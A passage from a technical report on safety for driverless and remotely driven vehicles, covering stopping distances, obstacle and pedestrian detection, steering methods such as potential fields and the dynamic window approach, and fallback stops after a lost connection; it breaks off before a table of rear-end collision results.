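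Under passive safety, someone can still walk into the stopped vehicle, and the vehicle may stop where others cannot avoid it, such as just past a blind corner. A stricter condition, passive friendly safety, also requires the vehicle to leave moving obstacles enough room to stop. A forklift travelling at 3 m/s needs 5.25 metres if its driver takes a second to react and it then brakes at 2 m/s². A tractor that stops across the forklift's path with less room than this is passively safe, but the forklift will hit it.

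The guarantee also fails if somebody moves faster than V or if the vehicle has not detected them. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) deals with limited sensor coverage by narrowing the vehicle's responsibility. Under its definition of passive orientation safety, a collision with something outside the sensors' view does not count against the vehicle if the vehicle has kept cautiously within the area it can observe. That rule is reasonable on a road with lanes, where a driver coming up from behind is expected to keep a distance, but it is a poor one for a yard, where a loader has no lane to stay in and may approach from the side.

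Because a vehicle that never moves counts as passively safe, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a vehicle obeying their conditions can still reach its waypoints and cross an intersection.

### Hidden people

A sensor with a range of 100 metres does not help if a trailer hides a person. The distance available for stopping is then the gap between the vehicle and the place where someone could appear. A cautious vehicle drives as if a person were about to walk out from the end of each trailer.

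The passive-safety bound limits the tractor's speed according to how far ahead a person could appear. Suppose the tractor holds a steady speed before braking at 3 m/s² and allows for a person walking at 1.5 m/s. Its maximum speed is then about 17 km/h if someone could appear eight metres ahead, about 8 km/h at three metres and about 5 km/h at two. The tractor's usual 15 km/h is therefore acceptable along the middle of the lane but too fast close to the ends of the trailers. Cameras on lamp posts could cover the area behind the trailers, but the tractor would then depend on a radio link again.

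### What counts as an obstacle

The National Research Council defined an obstacle as any feature that is a barrier to mobility, including deep mud and a slope that could roll the vehicle over. Whether something is an obstacle therefore depends on the vehicle and its path, since a kerb stops a delivery robot but not a lorry.

It also depends on speed. AFCEA, a military communications association, covers the same study in *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*, which gives figures for the HMMWV, a four-wheel-drive US Army truck.

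| Speed | Distance to stop | Smallest obstacle the truck must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 mph (8–16 km/h) | 15–25 ft (4.6–7.6 m) | 12 in (30 cm) |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 60 ft (18 m) | 6 in (15 cm) |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 110 ft (34 m) | 4 in (10 cm) |

A rock 15 centimetres across does little harm to the truck at walking pace but may damage it at 40 mph, so a faster vehicle has to detect smaller obstacles from farther away. The stopping distances are only a rough guide. With a fixed response time and fixed braking, doubling the speed at least doubles the stopping distance, but here it rises only from 60 feet to 110. The figures probably come from different surfaces.

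A more serious limitation of the obstacle sizes is that they concern damage to the truck. An adult lying on the ground may be less than 30 centimetres high, so a slow vehicle that ignored everything below the truck's limit could drive over them. Near people, a vehicle must treat anything it could hurt as an obstacle, even if hitting it wouldn't damage the vehicle. That includes a fallen worker, a crouching mechanic and a small child, who may all lack the upright outline that software uses to recognise a pedestrian.

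Detection also has to cover the whole space the vehicle and its load will pass through. A scanner that sweeps a single level plane at shin height can detect the wheels of a parked flatbed but miss the steel beams that stick out behind it at the height of the tractor's windscreen. Software can also mistake harmless objects for obstacles. Early software on the Army's experimental vehicles classified objects by shape alone, so the vehicles steered round clumps of grass as if they were rocks. With later versions, the vehicles pushed through brush, but only where people already knew it hid nothing solid.

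Holes are harder to detect than rocks. From a distance, a sensor can detect a hole only by the part of its far wall that shows over the near edge. If the sensor is h metres above the ground and the hole is w metres wide and R metres away, the visible part of the wall is about h × w/R metres high. For a ditch one metre wide and ten metres away, a sensor 60 centimetres up can detect only 6 centimetres of wall. Raising the sensor to 1.5 metres increases that to 15 centimetres. AFCEA likewise reports that a sensor about two feet up will not detect a hole in time, and recommends a height of at least five feet. Even with sensors two metres up, researchers in 2002 could not reliably detect holes more than 10 to 15 metres ahead.

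### What each sensor misses

Detection range depends on the object as well as the sensor. One radar that the National Research Council describes detected cars at 180 metres but people at only 50. For cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, detection depends largely on how many rows of the image the object fills. The council's rule of thumb was ten rows for a pair of cameras and probably five for lidar. If each row of a lidar image covers an angle of δ radians, the shortest object the lidar can reliably detect at a distance of R metres is about 5 × δ × R metres high.

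The lidar on the Army's experimental vehicle had a δ of 0.009. At 6.7 metres, the stopping distance from 5 m/s, it could detect objects at least 30 centimetres high, which is only just good enough for a person lying down. At 20.7 metres, the stopping distance from 10 m/s, it could detect only objects at least 93 centimetres high. Lidars have improved a great deal since then, but the same calculation applies to new ones.

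A camera with a narrower field of view captures an object in more rows of pixels, so it can detect the object from farther away. Using cameras that covered about four degrees, one researcher detected a 12-inch obstacle about 100 metres away. The council estimated that a 40-degree view might cut this distance to 20 metres. However, a vehicle with only the narrow view would miss someone walking in from the side, so designers often combine several sensors.

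| Sensor | How it detects an obstacle | What it misses or mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Software looks for shapes, colours and movement in the image | People in the dark, in glare or against a background of similar colour; anything in thick fog |
| Lidar | Times the return of laser pulses | Most of a hole; low objects between scan lines; still water, which reflects the pulse away. Dust can look like a wall |
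| Radar | Times the return of radio waves | Fine detail; some dry or non-metallic objects. Clutter produces many false alarms |
| Ultrasound | Times the echo of high-pitched sound | Anything more than a few metres away; soft clothing and slanted surfaces, which return little sound |
| Contact bumper | Closes a switch when something pushes it | Everything until it touches; anything above or below it |

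In a 2001 Army demonstration, experimental vehicles registered dust as a dense field of obstacles. They could not find a way through, and stopped or backed up until an operator stepped in. The council's committee, which watched the demonstration, concluded that relying on one sensor was risky and recommended using sensors that fail in different conditions. Radar, for instance, works in dust and fog, and a thermal camera can pick out a warm person at night.

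A contact bumper cannot provide passive safety, because the vehicle is still moving when it touches the person. At best, the vehicle stops before the bumper is fully compressed. If the bumper compresses by 10 centimetres and the brakes respond in 0.1 seconds and then slow the vehicle at 3 m/s², this works only up to about 1.9 km/h. At higher speeds a bumper can limit an injury but not prevent the collision, so it should be a last resort in case the other sensors fail.

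### Missed detections and false alarms

A detector usually gives each suspected obstacle a score, and engineers set the threshold score at which the vehicle brakes. With a lower threshold, the vehicle misses fewer people but brakes for more shadows and plastic bags. Raising the threshold has the reverse effect. Better sensors or software can reduce both errors at once.

The National Research Council gives the example of a 1998 pedestrian detector that found 80 per cent of the people in cluttered street scenes, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. At a lower threshold it found nearly all of them, but the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000. If such a detector checks 10,000 patches of each picture, the stricter setting gives one false alarm every ten pictures. The looser setting gives ten in every picture, so a vehicle that braked for each false alarm would hardly move.

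A vehicle can filter out random errors by waiting until a detection appears in several pictures in a row, since such errors seldom repeat in the same place. But at ten pictures a second, requiring three in a row adds 0.2 seconds to the response time, or another metre of travel at 5 m/s. Waiting also doesn't correct errors with a lasting cause; for example, the detector may miss a man in dark overalls against a dark wall in every picture.

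Where the threshold should be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, F the cost of a needless stop and H the cost of hitting someone. Braking is the better choice when

p > F/(F + H)

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake even when the chance that a person is there is only 0.1 per cent. In the freight yard, a needless stop wastes a few seconds, so a very low threshold for braking makes sense. On a busy road, it may cause the driver behind to crash, so a higher threshold is justified. Slowing down early is often a good compromise, because it allows time for more sensor readings and shortens the distance needed to stop.

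### Automatic braking in tests

Most of the public evidence on this ability comes from automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars and vans. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tests it with adult and child dummies. In October, IIHS (2026) published its first such ratings for commercial vehicles, covering seven cargo vans and four heavy pickups. In the pedestrian test, two vehicles rated good, three acceptable, four marginal and two poor. The two rated poor had no automatic braking.

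Several vehicles did worse at avoiding the child in daylight than the adult at night. In some runs the system detected the child dummy at a distance, then lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS suspects that the tall front ends are the cause, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror and their view passes over the bonnet. For example, suppose a sensor is 1.8 metres up and 1.7 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet that is 1.3 metres high. The bonnet hides the lower half of a child 1.1 metres tall once the child is about 2.5 metres from the bumper. A driverless vehicle with a high front therefore needs another sensor low down, or software that retains the detection and keeps braking after the child drops out of view.

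Darkness remains a common weakness. The marginal and poor systems failed to slow enough in most of the night runs with the adult dummy, and some vehicles did much worse with low beams than with high beams. The federal regulator, NHTSA, reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026) that current systems had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it too regards the right threshold as an open question.

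An earlier IIHS study used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare pedestrian crash rates for identical vehicles with and without a pedestrian crash avoidance system. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reports that vehicles with the system had 32 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian in daylight and 33 per cent fewer under artificial light. On unlit roads at night there was no difference. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* adds that there was also none on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning. The turning result matters for yard tractors because they turn often.

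The best systems have improved since then. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that only four of the first 23 vehicles in the institute's new night-time test earned the top rating, and more than half got a basic score or no credit. The two vans with good ratings in 2026 had to pass tests in both daylight and darkness, so equipment already on sale can do the task.

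Having automatic emergency braking is weak evidence that a vehicle can stop for a person. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have now fitted it to nearly all their new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). To count towards their pledge, a system only had to cut the vehicle's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The target was another vehicle, not a pedestrian. A car that slowed from 25 mph to 15 would qualify. Slowing that much removes 64 per cent of the car's kinetic energy, which could save a life, but passive safety requires the car to be at rest. Many current models do much better than the pledge required.

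Carmakers also design emergency braking to act late, because they expect the driver to deal with most hazards and don't want to annoy them with false alarms. A driverless vehicle can and must brake earlier and more gently, because nobody on board will make up for a missed detection.

Until detection works as well in the dark as in daylight, a fleet operator can compensate by running its vehicles more slowly in the dark. Suppose trials in the freight yard show that the tractor reliably detects an adult in dark clothes at 20 metres by day but only 5 metres in an unlit corner at night. With a one-metre margin and an allowance for someone walking towards it, the tractor could safely travel at about 30 km/h by day but only 10 km/h in that corner at night.

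## Steering around obstacles and people

If the tractor in the freight yard can only stop, a pallet that has fallen off a lorry into its lane will block it until somebody moves the pallet or takes over the steering. Stopping is usually enough when a person steps into the lane, because the person will walk on a moment later.

### When stopping is not enough

A waiting tractor blocks the lane for everything behind it, and rescuing stuck tractors can take more time than one remote operator has. Suppose a yard has 20 tractors, each meets an immovable object once an hour, and the operator needs four minutes to get it past. That makes 80 minutes of work every hour. Rescue also carries a risk, as Tesla's collisions under remote driving showed. And some places are bad to stop in, such as a level crossing, a fire exit or the path of a forklift.

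AFCEA reports that the National Research Council considers the least autonomy worth having to be the ability to travel from one point to another while avoiding obstacles. Remote operators may want help with steering even at very low speed, which is another reason to include it in the baseline. *Development of the "Discretized Dynamic Expanding Zones with Memory" Autonomous Mobility Algorithm* (Gothing, 2007) describes a remotely controlled tractor that searches for landmines at less than 0.5 km/h. Driving it was tedious, and its makers had Virginia Tech develop waypoint following and obstacle avoidance that could reduce the operator's fatigue.

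At higher speeds, a vehicle can steer around things it could not stop for in time. According to AFCEA, the Army's HMMWV can turn aside in 35 feet (11 metres) at 20 mph and 65 feet (20 metres) at 40 mph, about 60 per cent of its stopping distance at each speed. At 5 to 10 mph, swerving and stopping take almost the same distance, so a yard tractor at those speeds would gain very little by swerving.

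The case against requiring a vehicle to steer around obstacles on its own is first that it would have to detect more. To brake in its lane, it mainly has to monitor the space ahead, but to turn safely it must also detect anyone beside it. People nearby can also predict a vehicle's movement more easily if it slows down in a straight line than if it might turn either way. Once the vehicle has stopped, latency matters much less, so a remote operator can take time to choose a way around the obstacle, as the operators in the Swiss trial did.

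The National Research Council was describing what makes a vehicle useful, whereas the baseline covers what makes it fit to move among people. The baseline therefore includes stopping, and steering is usually the next capability beyond it. Steering becomes part of the baseline where standing still is itself dangerous or where nobody can come to help. A vehicle that steers itself must still be able to stop at every moment of the detour, and the main methods differ in how well they ensure this.

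### Potential fields

Most obstacle avoidance is reactive, meaning that many times a second, software picks the next small movement from the latest sensor readings without planning the whole route. The simplest reactive method steers the vehicle as if the goal attracted it and obstacles repelled it. Koren and Borenstein (1991) describe a version for a 125-kilogram robot called CARMEL in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*.

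Its input is a grid of ten-centimetre cells around the robot. Each cell holds a number c, which rises whenever a sensor registers something there. A cell at distance d pushes the robot away with an imaginary force of

F = k·W²·c/d²

where W is the robot's width and k is a constant. An obstacle twice as far away therefore pushes a quarter as hard. The goal pulls with a constant force. The software adds all the pushes and the pull together, and the direction of the total becomes the heading that the robot steers towards.

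The method needs very little computing, but adding the forces together discards information. In front of a wide wall, the push grows as the robot approaches until it cancels the pull, and the robot gets stuck even if the way round the end is clear. The same happens inside any U-shaped obstacle. At a doorway, the pushes from the two posts add up to a force pointing straight back from the opening, so the robot may turn away from a gap it could fit through.

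CARMEL also oscillated. Close to a wall, a small change in distance causes a large change in the commanded heading, and the robot has moved on by the time its steering responds. Let N be the change in commanded heading, in radians, for each metre of change in distance from the wall. If the robot travels at speed V, its steering takes about τ seconds to respond and its software updates every T seconds, the motion is stable only while

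N·V·(τ + T) < 1

At CARMEL's top speed of 0.8 m/s, with τ at 0.3 seconds and T at 0.065, the heading may change by no more than about two degrees for each centimetre. Doubling the speed would halve that limit. To rule out noisy readings, Koren and Borenstein tested this with the sensors switched off and the walls typed into the grid. In a narrow corridor, a single step in one wall set off widening swings that ended in a collision. They suggested that other researchers had missed the problem by working with simulations or slow robots. Koren and Borenstein gave up potential fields for a different method.

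Getting out of dead ends is easier, because software can detect that the robot is making no progress and use a separate planner to find a new route on a map.

### The dynamic window approach

The dynamic window approach searches only among movements the vehicle can make. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997), in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, used it to control a robot among people at up to 95 centimetres a second. It later became the default method in the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software.

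The input is the vehicle's present speed and turn rate, the limits of its motors and brakes, the positions of obstacles, and the direction of the goal. The candidates are pairs of a speed v and a turn rate ω, and each pair makes the vehicle follow an arc of radius v/ω. The software first drops every pair that the motors could not reach before the next update. It then drops every pair from which the vehicle could not stop before the first obstacle on its arc. *Dynamic Window Approach*, a page of software documentation, gives this condition as

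v ≤ √(2·dist·a)

where dist is the free distance along the arc and a is the braking rate. This is the stopping condition without the response time or safety margin. The software scores the remaining pairs with

G(v, ω) = α·heading + β·clearance + γ·speed

and sends the pair with the highest score to the motors. Dobrevski and Skočaj (2024), in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, explain that each term runs from 0 to 1. Heading measures how well the vehicle would point at the goal, clearance is the free distance along the arc, and α, β and γ are weights that the engineer chooses.

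For example, a small parcel robot, 60 centimetres across, is crossing the freight yard at 3 m/s. Its goal is straight ahead, but a post 20 centimetres thick stands in the way, with 3 metres of free space between it and the robot. A wall stands 3 metres to the left, and the ground to the right is open. The robot brakes at 3 m/s² after a response time of 0.3 seconds, and in the next quarter of a second it can reach any speed from 2.5 to 3.5 m/s. The table compares three candidates, with weights of 0.6 for heading and 0.2 each for clearance and speed. Heading is judged after one second of turning, and clearance gets the full score at 10 metres.

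| Candidate | Free distance | Needed to stop | Heading | Clearance | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at 3.5 m/s | 3.0 m | 3.1 m | – | – | – | Rejected |
| Left at 3.0 m/s, 0.3 rad/s | 7.5 m | 2.4 m | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Right at 2.5 m/s, 0.5 rad/s | 10 m or more | 1.8 m | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Going straight would hit the post, because the robot would need ten centimetres more to stop than it has. The published formula would have accepted this candidate, since it allows up to 4.2 m/s when the brakes act at once. An engineer therefore has to add the response time. Of the other two candidates, the left turn scores slightly higher. With weights of 0.4 for heading, 0.4 for clearance and 0.2 for speed, the right turn would score higher, at 0.88 to 0.83.

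That sensitivity is a practical problem. Dobrevski and Skočaj tried the weights in steps of 0.1 across 17 simulated rooms and found that different rooms needed different settings, so they trained a neural network to adjust the weights as the surroundings changed. The network alone cannot make the robot hit a fixed object, because the dynamic window still rejects any movement from which the robot could not stop in time.

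Looking only one step ahead causes another failure. Stachniss and Burgard, in *An Integrated Approach to Goal-directed Obstacle Avoidance under Dynamic Constraints*, sent a robot down a corridor and into an office. With the dynamic window approach, it reached the doorway too fast to turn, stopped, went back and then entered, which took 48.5 seconds. A planner that looked further ahead slowed the robot before the door and finished in 34.5 seconds. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, note that the original dynamic window approach is safe by construction but can fail to reach its goal.

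"Safe" here means safe around objects that stand still. Missura and Bennewitz note in *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach* that the standard method does not predict how other objects will move. If somebody is walking towards the robot, both are closing the distance between them, so a speed that passed the check may be too high.

### Velocity obstacles

Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, dealt with moving objects directly. Their method takes the position, size and velocity of each object as input, and works out which of the vehicle's own velocities would lead to a collision if nobody changed course. For a round vehicle A and a round obstacle B, with positions p, velocities v and radii r, the forbidden set is

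VO = { v_A : |(p_B + v_B·t) − (p_A + v_A·t)| ≤ r_A + r_B for some t ≥ 0 }

The software computes one such set for each object and looks for velocities that are outside every set and that the vehicle can reach in the next moment. It usually picks the one that points most directly at the goal.

Suppose the parcel robot is now moving at 2 m/s, and a loader 6 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the right is walking across its path at 1.5 m/s. Both will reach the same spot in three seconds. If the loader is also about 60 centimetres across, the two will collide if the robot continues straight ahead at any speed between about 1.7 and 2.4 m/s. The robot would pass behind the loader at 1.5 m/s and in front at 2.5 m/s.

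The calculation assumes that the loader keeps walking. Suppose the robot has slowed to 1.5 m/s and the loader suddenly stops in its path. The robot has 90 centimetres of free space and needs 83 to stop. It avoids the collision only because it also checks that it can stop in time, a check that is not part of the velocity obstacle. Recomputing the velocity obstacle many times a second helps when the loader changes pace gradually, but it cannot shorten the braking distance.

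If both parties avoid each other, the method can also make them zigzag, as van den Berg, Lin and Manocha explain in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*. Two robots on a collision course both turn aside. This frees their old courses, so both return to them and are on a collision course again. The authors' remedy is for each robot to make only half the correction, by averaging its current velocity with one outside the forbidden set. They proved that two robots doing this pick the same side and do not collide or oscillate.

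That proof holds only if both parties follow the rule, and a pedestrian looking at a phone makes no correction. The method lets engineers change how the correction is shared, so a cautious designer could assign all of it to the robot. But the rule then becomes the original velocity obstacle again, and the zigzag can return whenever the pedestrian does step aside.

### Freezing, second hazards and rollover

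In a crowd, a cautious vehicle may not be able to move at all. Pruc, Zilberstein and Biswas (2022), in *Dense Crowd Flow-Informed Path Planning*, describe this as the freezing robot problem, in which the software finds every way forward unsafe and the robot stops. Under the passive-safety bound, a robot moving at a steady 1 m/s, with the same brakes and response time as before, needs about 1.4 metres between itself and anyone who might walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. It cannot meet that bound at this speed in a station concourse where people pass within a metre.

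A robot that freezes in a crowd also gets in people's way. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, predict where pedestrians will walk and mark out the zone where the robot would freeze or obstruct them, so it can turn away early. They report over 80 per cent less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios. Pruc and colleagues instead treat the crowd as a current and let the robot travel with it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, trained a robot by trial and error to account for how people and robots make room for each other. They also found that a crowd can hide the walls a robot uses to work out its position, so it gets lost as well as stuck.

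A robot that relies on people to make room gives up some of the worst-case guarantee, since somebody may not move. This may be acceptable for a light robot at walking pace, but it is hard to justify for a tractor with a loaded trailer, which should wait or call for help.

A vehicle that swerves around a pallet may hit someone walking alongside it, particularly if its sensors have a narrow view. A trailer increases this risk because it cuts the corner, passing over ground that the tractor does not.

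A sharp turn can also tip the vehicle over. If its wheels are w metres apart, its centre of gravity is h metres up and it turns on a radius of r metres, a simple estimate of the limit is

v²/r < g·w/(2h)

where g is 9.8 m/s². For a vehicle with w at 2 metres and h at 1.5, the tightest safe radius is about 2.7 metres at 15 km/h but 27 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h). The tyres may slide before that, and a load that shifts will lower the limit. AFCEA likewise reports that a vehicle can change course suddenly at about 5 mph without danger, but risks losing control or rolling over above 30. The dynamic window approach can handle this easily, by dropping any pair of speed and turn rate that breaks the limit.

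### Why people need different treatment

The left turn in the worked example would take the parcel robot past the post with 16 centimetres to spare. The clearance score does not include this gap because it measures free distance along the arc, not room at the side. The gap is acceptable for a post, but a person standing there would probably jump, perhaps into the path of something else.

The usual way to steer around people is to keep a minimum distance from them, often taken from the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal space. Hall's zones describe people socialising while more or less stationary, so they may not suit a vehicle that approaches quickly. An alternative is to measure roughly how long the person has before contact, which is the distance between vehicle and person divided by the speed at which they are closing. At two metres, that is two seconds at a closing speed of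 1 m/s and half a second at 4 m/s.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, compared the two ideas in an experiment with 32 volunteers, who each met a wheeled robot head-on in a hallway. In some runs the robot steered by a "social force" method, a descendant of potential fields in which the push from a person depends on distance. In others the push depended on time to collision. For comparison, a trained operator drove the robot by remote control at a fixed 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. Each volunteer did five runs with each automatic method and five with one of the remote-controlled speeds, for 480 runs in all. The researchers told everyone that the robot was always driving itself. After every run, volunteers rated comfort, smoothness, distance and speed from 1 to 5.

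| | Distance-based | Time-based | Remote, 1.4 m/s | Remote, 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance | 0.73 m | 0.99 m | 0.95 m | 1.02 m |
| Median comfort rating | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Median smoothness rating | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The robot passed the volunteer without a collision in every run. The time-based method was clearly more comfortable than the distance-based one, but slower. Volunteers who met both the time-based method and remote control preferred the slower remote-controlled runs, even though the robot kept almost the same distance and the time-based method left them more time. The median ratings were equal, but ratings for remote control were higher overall, by a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Jafari and colleagues think volunteers preferred remote control because the operator drove more smoothly, but they don't know which features of a movement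 make it feel smooth.

The operator stood in the same hallway behind the robot, with a direct view of it, so this is not evidence for remote driving over a network. Operators often slowed down in pilot runs without a fixed speed, so the fixed-speed runs may understate how considerately a person would drive. The volunteers may already have been well disposed towards robots, and each met the robot alone. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), by the same team, reports that comfort did not rise over five remote-controlled runs in a row, so people did not simply get used to the robot.

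In outdoor trials with several pedestrians, the time-based robot stopped, backed up slightly and adjusted its course before going on. A robot that backs up must also be able to detect people behind it.

Simple prediction of pedestrians' movements added little in one test. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, programmed a robot to predict that a pedestrian would keep walking at the same velocity for two seconds, and to average the push over that time. Ten young men walked towards it in a corridor. Some thought the robot moved more smoothly with prediction, but the ratings were not significantly different with and without it. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A lone pedestrian in a straight corridor is also the easiest case to predict, so better prediction might still help where people turn, stop or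 walk in groups.

The settings in this study may also explain why time-based steering can feel abrupt. The push from a person becomes about 150 times stronger as the time to collision falls from 2.5 seconds to 1.5. With the distance-based method, it grows by only about 70 per cent for each metre the person comes closer.

People also need to predict the robot's movements. Roboticists call a movement legible if an onlooker can tell early where the robot is going. A robot that drifts to one side from ten metres away is more legible than one that goes straight and swerves at two metres, even if both pass at the same distance. Jafari, Tsai and Liu cite work by Greenberg and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more when its path curved mildly than when it turned sharply. Nothing makes a reactive method turn early, because it responds only when the push, the score or the forbidden set changes.

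### What reactive avoidance leaves out

A vehicle that stops and steers well may still drive very poorly. The National Research Council listed following the road, tracking other vehicles and avoiding obstacles as minimum requirements for road driving, and called these skills "necessary but not sufficient". City driving adds junctions, pedestrians, signs and signals. In 2002 the council's committee doubted that any driverless vehicle could reliably drive unaided for six minutes in moderate to heavy traffic. Robotaxis now do this every day, but they use a full automated driving system that does much more than reactive avoidance.

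The most obvious gap in a reactive planner is that it does not account for traffic rules. It treats an empty oncoming lane as free space and does not treat a red light or a solid line as an obstacle. It would cross a solid line to pass a parked van and might meet a car coming round a bend.

Reactive methods also take no account of intent. A stationary lorry with its reversing lights on produces the same velocity obstacle as a wall until it moves, whereas a yard worker would already be keeping clear. If a loader holds up a hand to keep the tractor back, the software registers a slightly wider obstacle and may steer round it. Reactive methods miss context too. Plastic tape around wet concrete may be too thin for a lidar to detect, and a hose across the lane may be low enough to drive over but connected to a tanker that is unloading fuel.

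A fleet operator can supply some of this knowledge in advance, for instance by marking the oncoming lane and the wet concrete as walls on the tractor's map. Somebody then has to update the map whenever the yard changes.

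## What the vehicle must do when the connection fails

While the link works, a remote operator can make up for much of what a driverless tractor's software lacks, for example by stopping the tractor short of wet concrete or guiding it round a fallen pallet. If the link fails, the operator may notice the frozen picture at once but cannot send a command. The tractor must therefore be able to respond to a lost connection without relying on a remote operator, however skilled.

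Redundant networks make connection failures rarer but can't prevent them all, because the vehicle maker doesn't control the masts or other people's data traffic (Brettin et al., 2026). A person can help only by leaving instructions beforehand. Once the link is gone, the vehicle has to detect the failure, choose a response, stop, warn others and stay put until help arrives.

### Detecting the failure

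The simplest detector is a timer on the vehicle that restarts whenever a fresh command arrives and applies the brakes when it runs out. Suppose the control room sends 20 commands a second and the timer runs for 0.3 seconds, so the brakes come on after six missed commands in a row. At 15 km/h the tractor covers 1.25 metres in that time, and braking at 3 m/s² adds another 2.9 metres. A shorter timer would reduce the stopping distance, but the tractor would also stop for harmless gaps like those in the Modena car's connection. Because losses tend to come in bursts, engineers can't work out how often this would happen from an average loss rate and have to measure it on the site itself.

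This timer doesn't help if only the video has frozen, because commands keep arriving on time from a driver who is looking at an old picture. To detect this, the tractor can timestamp each picture using its own clock. The control room sends back the timestamp of the picture on the driver's screen with every command, and the tractor subtracts it from the current time to find how old the picture is. If the age exceeds a limit, say half a second, the tractor brakes.

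Links often get worse before they fail. In a 2026 paper, Brettin and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Zhang, who recommended that a vehicle detect a likely loss early and take precautions while the operator still has control. Zhang also recommended a "self-survival function" that stops the vehicle, pulls it over or drives it to safety, depending on how long the link is down. The usual precaution before a loss is to slow down. Brettin and colleagues also describe work by Neumeier and Facchi, who send remotely driven vehicles only along routes with adequate network performance and slow them when performance drops.

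If a vehicle slows down whenever the connection delay reaches a single threshold, such as 250 milliseconds, it might switch in and out of its cautious mode several times a minute when the delay hovers around that limit. Engineers commonly use two thresholds to prevent this. The vehicle slows down at 250 milliseconds, for instance, and speeds up only after the delay has stayed below 200 milliseconds for several seconds.

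Detecting other kinds of deterioration is harder. In 2023, Baumann, Bengler and colleagues listed open questions for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute in *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"*. One was how a remotely operated vehicle can recognise that its sensors, brakes or connection have degraded.

### Choosing how to stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This condition need not be safe. Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A tractor that has stopped on a level crossing, for example, is in a stable, stopped condition, but a train can still hit it. Brettin and colleagues also argue that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal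 risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well.

Most regulations and guidance want the vehicle to slow down and steer to a stop in as safe a place as possible, according to Highways News' *CCAV and BSI issue new guidance on safe stopping of automated vehicles*. Reaching a safer place may itself be dangerous, however. Flaherty, in *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres*, describes guidance from the British Standards Institution (BSI) that weighs the risk of the manoeuvre against the risk at the place where the vehicle stops. In simplified form, the total risk is

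R = M + h × T

where M is the risk of the manoeuvre, h is the risk for each minute the vehicle stands there, and T is the number of minutes until someone recovers it.

Suppose stopping in the lane carries one unit of risk, and each minute spent there adds another. Pulling over means crossing a cycle lane, which carries five units, but each minute at the kerb adds only a tenth of a unit. Stopping in the lane is then safer if help arrives within about four and a half minutes, and pulling over is safer if it takes longer. But crossing the cycle lane is much riskier if the vehicle cannot detect cyclists beside it, so such a vehicle should usually stay in its lane.

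A maker can work out such choices in advance. The robotaxi company Cruise had five "degraded states" for faults in its cars. The engineering consultancy Exponent described them in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
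| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering clear of junctions and other high-risk areas |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

In the last three states, the car switches on its hazard lights and waits for field staff to collect it. A remotely driven car with no automation is in much the same position as a car in state 5 when it loses its remote operator, because nothing on board can steer it to the kerb.

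Some machines cannot simply stop. A drone has to hover, land or fly back, and a vessel keeps drifting after its engine stops.

### The driver behind

The usual fallback for remotely driven cars is to brake to a standstill in the lane. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) examined the danger this creates for the vehicle behind. They used drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit, and picked out about 186,000 start scenes in which one vehicle was clearly following another. In each, they supposed that the vehicle in front was remotely driven and had just lost its connection.

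They then simulated the driver behind with two models. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing for a fixed reaction time and then brakes at a steady 3.41 m/s², a rate between everyday and emergency braking. In the intelligent driver model, which traffic engineers use to simulate traffic flow, the driver continually adjusts the braking according to their speed and the gap ahead, and tends to brake more gently and for longer. The front vehicle braked at either 3.41 m/s² or half that rate. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

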